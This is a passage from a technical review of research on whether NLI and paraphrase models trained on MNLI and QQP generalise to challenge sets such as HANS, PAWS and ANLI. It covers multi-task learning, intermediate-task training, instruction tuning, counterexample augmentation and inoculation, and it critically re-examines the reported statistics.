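| HANS, subsequence | 70.3% |
| PAWS-QQP | 50.9% |
| ANLI, rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 66.0%, 53.5%, 49.6% |

The paper also lists 98.9% for HANS as a whole. That can't be right if the scores for the three parts are correct, because no model could then have scored above their average of 80.1% overall.

Models of this generation had essentially solved the lexical overlap part of HANS, but on constituent pairs the best model scored only about a point above the 70.0% that Tu and colleagues report for the smaller RoBERTa (125 million parameters). On subsequence pairs the lead was 6 points. The parts that remained difficult have the fewest counterexamples in MNLI. On PAWS-QQP, even the best model scored well below the roughly 72% it could have reached by always answering "not a paraphrase".

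Gupta and colleagues also gave the models trained on QQP 53 sets of simple questions, each testing one basic skill such as handling negation or synonyms. All the models scored above 89% on QQP, but none scored above 95% on even half of these sets. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off, and on several sets a larger version of a model scored 10 points below a smaller one. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters did no better than T5, which dates from 2019 and has 11 billion.

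Changing the training data had a clearer effect. Gupta and colleagues trained the same T5 on WANLI, an NLI dataset partly generated with GPT-3 and then checked by people. The model scored only 78.3% on the WANLI test set, but it showed no marked drop on any of the three parts of HANS.

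## Does training on related tasks improve accuracy on counterexamples?

Training on related tasks can help, but the evidence is uneven. Tu and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on several inference and paraphrase datasets at once. Both models did better on PAWS, but only BERT did better on HANS. On the Quora part of PAWS, both still scored below a rule that always answers "not a paraphrase". Tu and colleagues argue that the extra data helps a model learn from the few counterexamples already in its main training set.

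### Training on several datasets at once

In multi-task learning, the datasets share one pretrained network, and each has its own output layer. Tu and colleagues minimised the sum of the average losses on the datasets, each with a weight of 1:

$$L = \sum_{d} \frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d} \ell_d(x_i, y_i)$$

Here n_d is the number of examples in dataset d, and ℓ_d is the loss on one example, computed with that dataset's output layer. Training on an MNLI pair therefore updates the shared network and the MNLI layer, but not the QQP layer.

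One dataset is the target, and the others are auxiliary:

| Target | Auxiliary datasets | Challenge set used as the test |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | SNLI (549,000 pairs), QQP (364,000), PAWS (60,000) | HANS |
| QQP | MNLI (393,000 pairs), SNLI (549,000), HANS (30,000) | PAWS |

For each task, the model trains on the other task's challenge set, in the hope that practice with word order carries over. It never trains on the challenge set used to test it.

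With weights of 1, the formula gives every dataset the same total influence, so one HANS pair counts about 12 times as much as one QQP pair. Tu and colleagues describe this as equivalent to sampling from each dataset in proportion to its size, but proportional sampling would count all pairs equally. The difference probably matters little, since they saw no significant change when they varied the weights.

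The results are averages over five runs with the smaller versions of both models:

| Model | Training | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS-QQP | PAWS-Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Target only | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 | 46.9 |
| BERT | Multi-task | 83.7 | 68.2 | 91.3 | 45.9 | 52.0 |
| RoBERTa | Target only | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 | 49.6 |
| RoBERTa | Multi-task | 86.4 | 72.8 | 91.7 | 51.7 | 57.7 |

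Multi-task learning didn't hurt in-distribution accuracy on QQP, but both models lost about a point on MNLI, which is several times the usual variation between runs. Tu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that multi-task learning doesn't hurt in-distribution accuracy.

### A gain on one part of HANS

BERT's gain on HANS came almost entirely from the lexical overlap pairs, where its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. Its accuracy also rose from 59.1% to 61.9% on constituent pairs and from 52.7% to 53.1% on subsequence pairs, but both gains are within the variation between runs. RoBERTa already scored 88.5% on lexical overlap without the auxiliary data, so it had less to gain there, and it lost about 5 points on constituent pairs. The larger RoBERTa didn't benefit either (77.1% before and 75.7% after).

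Tu and colleagues link this pattern to the counterexamples in MNLI, 85% of which are lexical overlap cases. If auxiliary data only helps a model learn from counterexamples already in its training set, it should help least with the types that are rare there.

The size of BERT's gain is uncertain. The paper marks it as significant at p < 0.001, but it gives two different standard deviations for BERT's original HANS score, 3.4 points in one table and 0.2 in another. With the larger value, the usual test statistic is

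$$t = \frac{68.2 - 62.5}{\sqrt{(3.4^2 + 1.8^2)/5}} \approx 3.3,$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. The larger value is more plausible, because BERT's scores on the lexical overlap and constituent parts each had a standard deviation of almost 5 points. The gain is therefore probably real, but five runs don't establish it as firmly as the paper implies.

### Are the gains on PAWS real learning?

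The gains on PAWS-QQP are larger, at 9 to 10 points, and well outside the variation between runs. But both scores are still far below the roughly 72% that a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". Without accuracy on each class, the gains could just mean that the models gave that answer more often.

Suppose a model answers "not a paraphrase" for a share q of the pairs, regardless of their meaning. About 28% of the PAWS-QQP pairs are paraphrases, so its accuracy would be

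$$0.28\,(1-q) + 0.72\,q = 0.28 + 0.44\,q.$$

BERT's rise from 36.1% to 45.9% would then require only that q increase from about 18% to 41%, with no better understanding of word order.

PAWS-Wiki is a better check because its classes are closer in size. A model could score at most 55.8% on it without using the sentences' meaning. RoBERTa's 57.7% is slightly above this limit, so RoBERTa probably learned to distinguish some paraphrases from non-paraphrases. BERT's 52.0% is below the limit and is consistent with either explanation.

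### Which auxiliary data matters?

The models might have learned directly from the auxiliary challenge sets that shared words are unreliable. To test this, Tu and colleagues trained BERT with one auxiliary dataset left out at a time. The table shows accuracy with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Target and test | Dataset left out | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, tested on HANS | None | 68.2 ± 1.8 | |
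| | PAWS | 64.6 ± 3.5 | −3.6 |
| | QQP | 63.2 ± 3.7 | −5.0 |
| | SNLI | 66.9 ± 1.5 | −1.3 |
| QQP, tested on PAWS-QQP | None | 45.9 ± 2.1 | |
| | HANS | 45.3 ± 1.8 | −0.6 |
| | MNLI | 42.3 ± 1.8 | −3.6 |
| | SNLI | 44.2 ± 1.3 | −1.7 |

For both targets, removing the other task's ordinary dataset lowered accuracy the most. Tu and colleagues conclude that the challenge sets aren't much more helpful than ordinary data. This is convincing for HANS, whose removal made almost no difference, but less so for PAWS, which contributed nearly as much as QQP with only a sixth as many pairs. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the ranking of the datasets could be partly due to chance.

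A second experiment removed only the counterexamples from QQP or MNLI, again with BERT and with QQP as the target:

| Removed from the training data | PAWS-QQP accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9 |
| 228 counterexamples in QQP | 38.2 |
| 228 random QQP pairs | 44.3 |
| 727 counterexamples in MNLI | 44.3 |
| 727 random MNLI pairs | 45.0 |

Removing the QQP counterexamples lowered BERT's accuracy by 7.7 points, to only about 2 points above its score without auxiliary data. Removing the MNLI counterexamples lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, hardly more than removing random pairs did. Tu and colleagues therefore conclude that the auxiliary data reduces the number of examples of a pattern that a model needs in the target dataset, rather than supplying the missing pattern itself. A model that has already learned to compare sentences from a million other pairs might need fewer QQP examples to learn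 that word order matters.

The five runs leave little doubt that the 228 pairs matter to the multi-task model. Removing them lowered accuracy by 6.1 points more than removing random pairs did, and the standard deviations were only 0.7 and 0.3 points. But the conclusion is about the benefit of multi-task learning, which requires a fourth result that the paper doesn't have:

| | With the 228 pairs | Without them |
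|---|---|---|
| QQP only | 36.1 | not tested |
| Multi-task | 45.9 | 38.2 |

If the model trained only on QQP still scored about 36% without the 228 pairs, most of the multi-task gain would depend on them, as Tu and colleagues argue. If it fell to about 28%, the score for always answering "paraphrase", the multi-task model would lead by about 10 points with or without the pairs, so the gain would not depend on them. Some fall would be expected if Tu and colleagues are right that pretrained models learn from such pairs even without auxiliary data. The actual score is probably between 28% and 36%.

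The evidence against direct transfer from the auxiliary counterexamples is also incomplete. Tu and colleagues removed the 727 MNLI pairs and left out HANS, with its 15,000 non-entailed pairs, in separate tests, so the training data always included one of the two sets of counterexamples. Removing both together would have been a stronger test.

### Training on one task before another

A model can also learn the related task before the target task. In *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018) fine-tuned BERT-Large on an intermediate dataset and then on each of the GLUE tasks. Training on MNLI first raised its accuracy on RTE, an inference dataset with only about 2,500 training pairs, from 70.0% to 83.4%. It also made failed runs, in which the model does no better than guessing, much rarer.

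Accuracy did not improve on the two largest datasets, QQP and MNLI. BERT scored 91.5% on QQP without MNLI and 91.4% with it, and 86.2% on MNLI without QQP and 86.1% with it. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, however, training on each of these datasets improved accuracy on the other's challenge set. An ordinary test set has too few counterexamples to show such a benefit.

Phang and colleagues also compared the two orders of training, using GPT, an early generative model from OpenAI:

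| Training | RTE accuracy |
|---|---|
| RTE only | 54.2 |
| MNLI, then RTE | 70.4 |
| MNLI and RTE together | 68.6 |
| Both together, then RTE | 67.5 |

They conclude that simple multi-task learning appears to work less well than training in sequence. But RTE's development set has fewer than 300 pairs, so the 1.8-point difference between the first two methods that use MNLI is about five pairs. Joint training also drew examples in proportion to dataset size, so fewer than 1 in 100 came from RTE.

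One of their intermediate tasks seems well suited to PAWS. The model had to tell real sentences from ones in which a program had swapped two to four pairs of words. BERT scored lower on most GLUE tasks when it was trained on this task first, including a drop from 91.5% to 90.8% on QQP. PAWS didn't exist yet, so the experiment doesn't show whether the task would have made BERT more sensitive to word order there.

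The benefits of an intermediate task also depend on the model. *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues, 2020) tested 110 combinations of 11 intermediate and 10 target tasks with RoBERTa-large, running each three times. Without intermediate training, the model scored 83.5% on RTE. Training on MNLI beforehand raised that score by 3.1 points, while training on QQP lowered it by 2.4 points. In the earlier study, QQP had raised BERT's RTE score by 4.7 points. Across all ten target tasks, QQP lowered RoBERTa-large's average score by 7.1 points, partly because it led to more failed runs.

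Pruksachatkun and colleagues suspect that training on an intermediate task makes a model forget some of what it learned in pretraining. When scores on the target tasks fell, so did scores on tasks similar to pretraining, such as spotting a randomly replaced word. Yet QQP was the most useful auxiliary dataset for HANS when Tu and colleagues trained on the target and auxiliary datasets together. Joint training may avoid some of the damage because the target task is present throughout. This is a guess, since neither study of intermediate tasks used HANS or PAWS.

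### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is multi-task learning on a much larger scale. Each example comes with a written instruction, such as "Does the second sentence follow from the first?", and the model answers in words. It needs no separate output layer for each dataset, so it can attempt tasks that were not in its training data.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model with 137 billion parameters on 62 datasets and called the result FLAN. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset and used at most 30,000 of its examples. The datasets include MNLI, SNLI and ANLI for inference, and QQP and PAWS-Wiki for paraphrase.

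"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tested FLAN on new tasks by grouping the datasets by type and training a separate model for each type tested, leaving that type out. Inference and paraphrase were considered so similar that both were left out when testing either. The scores on these two tasks are out-of-distribution in a strong sense, because the model had no labelled examples of either.

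Tuning on other tasks still raised accuracy. On the three ANLI rounds, it rose from 39–40% to 47.7%, 43.9% and 47.0%. On PAWS-Wiki, with a few solved examples in the prompt, it rose from 53.5% to 66.2%. With instructions alone, FLAN averaged 61.5% on PAWS-Wiki, 30 points below the 91.9% of a model fine-tuned on the dataset. A PAWS score can therefore depend heavily on whether the training data included PAWS.

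In these experiments, instruction tuning improved accuracy on new tasks for models with 68 billion parameters or more, but lowered it for those with 8 billion or fewer. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) found a benefit with only 3 billion parameters. They suggest that their model's different pretraining and their more varied instructions may explain the disagreement.

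### Which mixtures contain the challenge sets?

Once a model has trained on PAWS or ANLI, its score on the same dataset measures in-distribution accuracy, even if the test pairs were not in its training data. About 12,000 PAWS training pairs were enough to bring BERT-type models to around 90% accuracy, and FLAN allows up to 30,000 training examples per dataset.

| Mixture | MNLI | ANLI | QQP | PAWS-Wiki |
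|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN (2021), when testing inference or paraphrase | no | no | no | no |
| FLAN (2021), when testing other tasks | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| T0 (2021) | no | no | yes | yes |
| Flan 2022 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

ANLI is an out-of-distribution test for T0, but PAWS-Wiki is not. Sanh and colleagues, who built T0, searched its pretraining data for ANLI's test text. They found matches for 337 of 1,000 premises but only 6 of 1,000 hypotheses, so T0 is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

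Sanh and colleagues defend training on paraphrases before testing inference. They argue that a paraphrase requires entailment in both directions, and one of them found almost no paraphrases among the entailed pairs in ANLI and RTE. They also cite the finding that training first on QQP lowers accuracy on RTE. These arguments are reasonable for ANLI but weaker for HANS, because PAWS trains a model on the kind of word-order change that many HANS pairs test. Leaving PAWS out of the auxiliary data lowered BERT's score on HANS by 3.6 points, although that difference is uncertain.

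In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) released Flan 2022, a collection of 1,836 tasks that combines the original FLAN data, the collection behind T0 and Super-Natural Instructions. Models such as Flan-T5 train on the whole mixture, with no separate version for each test, so Longpre and colleagues count four inference datasets as "held-in", meaning that the training mixture includes the same tasks. Accuracy on held-in tasks peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined as they added more, though the decline was smaller in larger models. *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (2023) uses the same 1,836 tasks for a different family of models. In *tasksource*, Sileo (2023) fine-tuned a text encoder, the same type of model as BERT, on more than 500 English tasks.

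More recently, developers have added such data before fine-tuning begins. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2's midtraining, a stage between pretraining on web text and final tuning, samples from a data pool that includes 17 billion tokens of FLAN data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that FLAN data makes up 5% of the roughly 100 billion midtraining tokens for OLMo 2's successor. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes another model whose developers reused the OLMo 2 mixture. A model without instruction tuning may therefore still have been trained on labelled inference and paraphrase pairs.

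A model trained on FLAN data hasn't necessarily seen a particular challenge set. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that OLMo 2's developers removed the training, validation and test examples of evaluation benchmarks from their FLAN data. This would have removed PAWS or ANLI only if the developers counted those datasets among the benchmarks.

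## How far do gains from adding counterexamples to the training data reach?

Adding counterexamples to the training data makes most models accurate on new pairs of the same kind, usually with little loss of accuracy on ordinary examples. The gains carry over only partly to other sentence constructions, and a model sometimes replaces one shortcut with another. BERT scored 100% on HANS after training on MNLI and HANS-like pairs, but only about 64% on the types of pairs that its training data left out.

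### Nearly solving HANS and PAWS

McCoy and colleagues used the 30 HANS templates to generate 30,000 pairs that do not appear in HANS. They added these to MNLI, making it about 8% larger, and retrained their four models on the combined data. All figures are accuracies in percent, and the last column shows MNLI accuracy without and with the added pairs.

| Model | HANS, entailed (average) | Not entailed: lexical overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | MNLI |
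|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 96 | 26 | 74 | 100 | 72.4 → 66.0 |
| ESIM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77.3 → 77.6 |
| SPINN | 97 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 67.0 → 63.9 |
| BERT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84.1 → 84.4 |

After training on counterexamples, ESIM improved from 1% or 2% on the non-entailed pairs, so even a network without BERT's pretraining can learn these templates. Decomposable Attention got every constituent counterexample right although it has no information about word order. Single words such as "if", "or" and "probably" are enough to decide those pairs, so a model can get them all right without any grasp of sentence structure.

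Zhang and colleagues did the same for paraphrases, adding about 12,000 PAWS-QQP pairs to QQP:

| Model | PAWS-QQP accuracy | PAWS-QQP ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 29.0 → 30.0 | 27.1 → 27.3 |
| BiLSTM | 34.8 → 57.6 | 37.9 → 52.3 |
| ESIM | 38.9 → 66.5 | 26.9 → 48.1 |
| Decomposable Attention | 33.3 → 67.4 | 26.3 → 51.1 |
| DIIN | 32.8 → 83.8 | 32.4 → 77.8 |
| BERT | 33.5 → 85.0 | 35.1 → 83.1 |

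BERT's accuracy on ordinary QQP pairs stayed at 90.5%. On the counterexamples, only BERT and DIIN beat the roughly 72% accuracy of always answering "not a paraphrase". But the ranking scores of the BiLSTM, ESIM and Decomposable Attention rose well above chance, so these models learned something too. The bag-of-words model learned almost nothing because it represents two questions with the same words nearly identically.

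DIIN, which has 590,000 parameters and no pretraining beyond word vectors, came within about a point of BERT's accuracy on PAWS. So pretraining isn't essential for PAWS once the training data contains thousands of counterexample pairs. With 6,000 added pairs, both models reached a ranking score of about 74, and both were still improving at 12,000.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

If a little extra training fixes a failure, the problem may have been the original training data rather than the model. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) base a test on this idea in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They take a model trained on an ordinary dataset and train it further on at most 1,000 examples from a challenge set. Then they measure its accuracy on held-out examples from both datasets.

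| Result | Likely explanation | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge accuracy catches up, and ordinary accuracy holds | The original training data had a gap | Word overlap |
| Neither changes much | The model can't easily learn what the test requires | Spelling errors |
| Ordinary accuracy falls | The two datasets conflict, for example because they contain different artefacts | Numerical reasoning |

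Liu and colleagues trained ESIM and Decomposable Attention on MNLI, then fine-tuned them on examples from the stress tests by Naik, Ravichander and colleagues. The word-overlap test adds "and true is true" to every hypothesis. After fine-tuning on 100 of its examples, fewer than 0.03% of the number in MNLI, ESIM closed over 90% of the gap between its scores on MNLI and on this test. The spelling test has hypotheses with misspellings, such as "I have disobeyed your ordets". Neither model improved much on it, nor did a version of ESIM that also processes words letter by letter.

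On the numerical test, 100 examples were enough for ESIM to catch up completely, but its MNLI accuracy fell substantially. It seems unlikely that ESIM learned arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that three rules label most of the 7,596 pairs correctly without using the numbers at all:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction" (1,235 correct).
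2. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral" (2,532 correct out of 2,664).
3. Otherwise, answer "entailment" (2,466 correct out of 3,697).

$$\frac{1235 + 2532 + 2466}{7596} \approx 82\%$$

The word-overlap result has a similar weakness. Every hypothesis in that test ends with the same phrase, so ESIM only had to learn to ignore that phrase to recover. The recovery doesn't show that ESIM relied any less on shared words in other sentences.

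Accuracy on the original task can also fall because of the order of training rather than a conflict between the datasets. *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* reports training InferSent, a network that predates BERT, on SNLI and 40,000 pairs of comparisons such as "the woman is more cheerful than the man". Training on SNLI first and then only on the comparisons lowered its SNLI accuracy from 84.8% to 56.4%, while training on both together from the start gave 85.0%. It got almost all the comparisons right either way.

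The experiments with HANS-like and PAWS pairs also mixed old and new data, which may be why BERT's performance on MNLI and QQP did not drop. Forgetting is still a concern in recent work. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses large language models to write counterexamples and a balanced training scheme to limit forgetting.

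### Learning the dataset instead of the skill

A model that scores well after inoculation may have learned a general skill or only one dataset. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, distinguished these possibilities for a BERT model already trained on MNLI by making the test examples differ from the added training examples in one respect at a time.

One skill tested was comparing numbers. For example, a premise that there are 3 apples on a table entails that there are more than 2. BERT initially scored 39.8% on such pairs. After about 10,000 training examples, it seemed to have learned the skill, even on sentence templates it hadn't trained on. By the logic of inoculation, the low initial score reflected a gap in MNLI rather than a limitation of the model.

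Rozen and colleagues then trained BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49. On pairs with numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299, its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples, and more examples no longer seemed to help. They suspect that BERT had mostly memorised pairs of numbers. This would have been easy, because 20 numbers form only 400 ordered pairs, and 20,000 examples would show each pair about 50 times. BERT may also have got some of the new pairs right without comparing sizes, because two different exact numbers, such as "3 apples" and "5 apples", contradict each other in this dataset whichever is larger.

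The other skill was recognising that "lend Italy some of their land" means the same as "lend some of their land to Italy". The contradictory hypotheses left out the land and kept only "lend Italy". Before the extra training, BERT was right on 99.9% of the entailed pairs and 2.3% of the contradictions, as expected of a model that relies on word overlap. Adding about 4,000 examples raised its accuracy on the contradictions to 90%. The gain carried over well to verbs that BERT hadn't seen in the added pairs. But training on short, simple sentences worked less well for long, complex ones than training on complex sentences did.

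To show that a model no longer relies on a shortcut, a test set needs counterexamples built differently from those added to the training data. It also needs pairs for which the shortcut gives the right answer, because a model that had learned the opposite shortcut, rejecting every pair with shared words, would get all the counterexamples right.

### Leaving HANS constructions out of training

HANS contains pairs of both kinds, so McCoy and colleagues could check for this. They trained each model five more times, each time leaving six of the 30 pair types out of the added data and testing the model on those six. Each type was left out once.

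BERT's average accuracy on the withheld non-entailed types rose from 12% with MNLI alone to 56%, but on the withheld entailed types it fell from 98% to 73%. Overall accuracy therefore rose only from 55% to 64%, compared with 100% when the training data included all 30 types. Accuracy varied widely between constructions. In this table, the first figure in each cell is for BERT trained on MNLI alone, and the second is for BERT trained with HANS-like pairs but without the type being tested.

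| Withheld construction | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase such as "behind the manager" (lexical overlap) | 100% → 100% | 25% → 97% |
| Relative clause (lexical overlap) | 99% → 100% | 18% → 84% |
| Adverb such as "certainly" or "probably" | 100% → 96% | 8% → 84% |
| Clause after a verb such as "remembered" or "said" | 99% → 43% | 22% → 98% |
| Clause after a conjunction such as "because" or "if" | 100% → 3% | 49% → 100% |
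| Passive | 100% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The first three rows show real transfer. For instance, none of the added pairs began with adverbs like "probably" or "certainly", yet BERT learned to reject the hypothesis "The artists saw the authors" when the premise was "Probably the artists saw the authors", and still accepted it when the premise began with "Certainly" instead. BERT must have used what it had learned about these words outside those pairs.

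The passives gave the opposite result. When all the passives in the added data were non-entailed, BERT classified every entailed passive as non-entailed. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. In another run, all the added passives were entailed, and BERT classified every non-entailed passive as entailed.

BERT also lost nearly all of its ability to distinguish "if" from "because", and rejected almost every clause after such words as not entailed. It may have learned to reject any hypothesis copied from just after an opening conjunction, because the added data still contained non-entailed pairs like "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived" and "The actors presented the doctors".

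### Transfer to other datasets

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparisons from *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, after training it on all 30 types of HANS-like pair. HANS has no comparisons and uses different words. On short non-entailed pairs, accuracy rose from 28% to 73%. This is good evidence of transfer, because BERT still got every entailed pair right and so wasn't just rejecting more pairs. But on long non-entailed pairs, accuracy rose only from 26% to 33%. These pairs contain phrases such as "the dog with glasses in a white dress", whereas most HANS sentences are short.

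For paraphrases, Zhang and colleagues tested transfer between Quora questions and Wikipedia sentences, using DIIN instead of BERT. The table gives ranking scores.

| Added to QQP | PAWS-QQP | PAWS-Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.4 | 46.0 |
| PAWS-QQP (12,000 pairs) | 77.8 | 70.5 |
| PAWS-Wiki (49,000 pairs) | 58.5 | 92.9 |
| PAWS-Wiki and 30,000 more Wikipedia pairs made by swapping words | 70.6 | 93.5 |
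| All of these | 89.9 | 93.8 |

Training on pairs from a different source than the test set improved scores a little over half as much as training on pairs from the same source. On PAWS-Wiki, for example, training on Quora pairs raised the score by 24.5 points, while training on Wikipedia pairs raised it by 46.9.

The source of the text explains only part of this difference. All PAWS-QQP pairs come from swapping words, while PAWS-Wiki also contains many back translations. When Zhang and colleagues added more word-swapped pairs from Wikipedia, the PAWS-QQP score rose by another 12 points, even though the PAWS-QQP sentences come from Quora. How a program altered the sentences thus seems to matter as much as their topic and style. Since the same program swapped the words in both sources, these results don't show whether DIIN would handle other kinds of changes in word order.

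### A few hundred inverted sentences

Adding pairs built from the test's own templates makes the test much easier. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, avoided this by making new pairs from MNLI's sentences. They used two transformations, illustrated here with the sentence "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos":

- Inversion swaps the subject and the object, which gives "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and changes the meaning.
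- Passivisation gives "16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection", which keeps the meaning. Combined with inversion, it gives "This small collection is contained by 16 El Grecos", which doesn't.

They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and trained BERT at least five times on each mixture. MNLI accuracy stayed at about 84%. Inversion worked best when the original sentence was the premise and the inverted one was the hypothesis. Accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS rose from 28% to 46% with 101 pairs, 71% with 405 and 73% with 1,215. Adding 405 pairs, about 0.1% of MNLI, produced most of the gain. On plain subject-object swaps, BERT's accuracy rose from 19% to 53% with 101 pairs and to 100% with 405.

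The gain came even though some labels were wrong. The program labelled every inversion as non-entailed, but "The buyer met the seller" more or less entails "The seller met the buyer". The kind of pair mattered more than these errors. Passivisation alone helped much less than inversion, and adding MNLI pairs with shuffled words and random labels didn't help at all. Inversions also helped less when paired with the original MNLI premise, where the best result was 44%. Such pairs often don't share all their words, so they may be weaker evidence against the shortcut. For example, the El Greco premise, "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection", has no form of "contain".

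Accuracy also fell on lexical overlap pairs that are entailed, from 96% to 77% with 1,215 inversions. To see whether BERT had learned to distinguish the two kinds or had just become more likely to answer "non-entailment", one can average its scores on matching constructions. If it had simply rejected more pairs regardless of meaning, the losses on entailed pairs would cancel the gains. These are the results without and with the 1,215 inversions:

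| Construction | Entailed | Non-entailed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase such as "behind the manager" | 100 → 86 | 41 → 89 | 70.5 → 87.5 |
| Relative clause | 99 → 89 | 33 → 83 | 66 → 86 |
| Conjunction | 83 → 66 | 45 → 81 | 64 → 73.5 |
| Passive | 100 → 67 | 1 → 13 | 50.5 → 40 |

The first three averages rose by 10 to 20 points, so BERT learned something general about who does what to whom from inversions alone. Min and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT had already learned some of the necessary grammar in pretraining.

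On passives, BERT became worse than chance. In the entailed pairs, the two nouns change places, as in "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", while in the non-entailed pairs they keep their order. BERT rejected 33% of the entailed pairs and only 13% of the others, which suggests that it had partly learned to reject any hypothesis with swapped nouns. That rule can't explain all of the results, because BERT became much better at rejecting pairs such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" and "The banker called the tourists", where the nouns keep their order.

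The inversions had little effect on the other two parts of HANS. On non-entailed subsequence pairs, accuracy rose from 5% to 23%, which Min and colleagues describe as a moderate but significant improvement. But accuracy on entailed subsequence pairs fell from 99% to 85%, so the average rose only from 52% to 54%. On constituent pairs, the average rose from 56% to 57.5%. The clearest gain on a single subsequence type, from 2% to 50%, was on pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary".

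Min and colleagues conclude that inversion alone is more effective than a mixture of inversions and passives, which is true for the counterexamples but not when entailed pairs are included. With 405 mixed pairs, BERT scored 92% on entailed lexical overlap pairs and 64% on non-entailed ones, an average of 78%. With 405 inversions, it scored 77% and 71%, an average of 74%. The mixture probably helped because it also contained entailed pairs in which the nouns change places.

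### How many counterexamples are enough?

Training on 405 inversions was enough for BERT to solve subject-object swaps, but its PAWS score had not leveled off at 12,000 pairs. In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) studied the question with an artificial task that let them control both the shortcut and the valid rule.

Each input is a sequence of ten numbers. In one version, the correct label is 1 if two equal numbers stand next to each other and 0 otherwise. The shortcut is to answer 1 whenever the number 2 appears. In the 200,000 initial training examples, a 2 appears exactly when there is a repeat, so the shortcut is always right. Jha and colleagues then added up to 100,000 counterexamples of each of two types and trained an LSTM, without any pretraining:

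| Counterexample | Correct label | Counterpart in NLI |
|---|---|---|
| A 2 but no repeat | 0 | Shared words without entailment |
| A repeat but no 2 | 1 | Entailment without shared words |

The counterexamples in HANS, PAWS and the inverted MNLI sentences are all of the kind in the first row. A program can generate such pairs easily, but people usually have to write pairs in which one sentence entails the other in different words. In the artificial task, adding sequences with a 2 but no repeat taught the network not to answer 1 just because it saw a 2, but the network still often failed to recognise a repeat when there was no 2. Jha and colleagues conclude that a model can unlearn a shortcut without learning the valid rule.

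Adding a few sequences with a repeat but no 2 could do harm. As their number grew to about 2,000, or 1% of the training data, accuracy rose on sequences of this type but stayed flat or fell on sequences with neither a 2 nor a repeat. The network seemed to be replacing "no 2 means 0" with "no 2 means 1". Accuracy rose on all types together only with more examples than that. Someone who tested the network only on the added type of counterexample would have seen a steady improvement and missed the new shortcut.

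The number of counterexamples needed also depended on how hard the valid rule was to learn. When the rule was that the sequence contains a 1, the network learned it even with only one counterexample (a sequence with a 2 but no 1) for every 10,000 ordinary examples. When the rule involved repeats, even one counterexample for every ordinary example often wasn't enough.

These thresholds probably don't apply directly to BERT. Nearly all of MNLI's roughly 130,000 entailed pairs have at least one word in the hypothesis that isn't in the premise; McCoy and colleagues count only 2,158 that don't. BERT also starts with knowledge from pretraining. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, find that how easily a feature can be extracted from a pretrained model's vectors helps predict whether the model will use that feature or a shortcut after fine-tuning.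 This could explain why BERT learned subject-object swaps from counterexamples that made up only 0.1% of its training data.

More varied counterexamples may extend the gains. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes an experiment with two models that process both images and text, one from the Llama 3.2 family and one from the Qwen2.5 family. As the training data covered more types of misleading correlation, both models became more accurate on types they hadn't trained on. But they became less accurate on ordinary examples without such correlations, possibly because they had learned new shortcuts.

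## Does training on minimally edited pairs help?

Minimally edited pairs make good tests, but as NLI training data they have mostly been no better than the same number of ordinary pairs. A minimal edit changes the correct label by changing as few words as possible. For example, the premise "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" entails "There is an elderly woman in a crowd". Changing "woman" to "person" in the premise makes the correct label neutral. The hypothesis stays the same, so a model that ignores the premise must get at least one of the two pairs wrong.

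A contrast set is a group of minimally edited examples for testing a model, and counterfactually augmented data is training data that includes such examples. Unlike template-built counterexamples, both start from existing examples.

### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that the makers of a dataset should edit some of its test examples by hand. No model takes part, so the results don't depend on one model's weaknesses, as they do in ANLI. The team built contrast sets for ten datasets, none of them for NLI, and usually needed one to three minutes per edit. They then tested strong models of the time, trained only on the original data. Consistency is the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edit right. Here are five of the ten results, in percent:

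| Task | Model | Original examples | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
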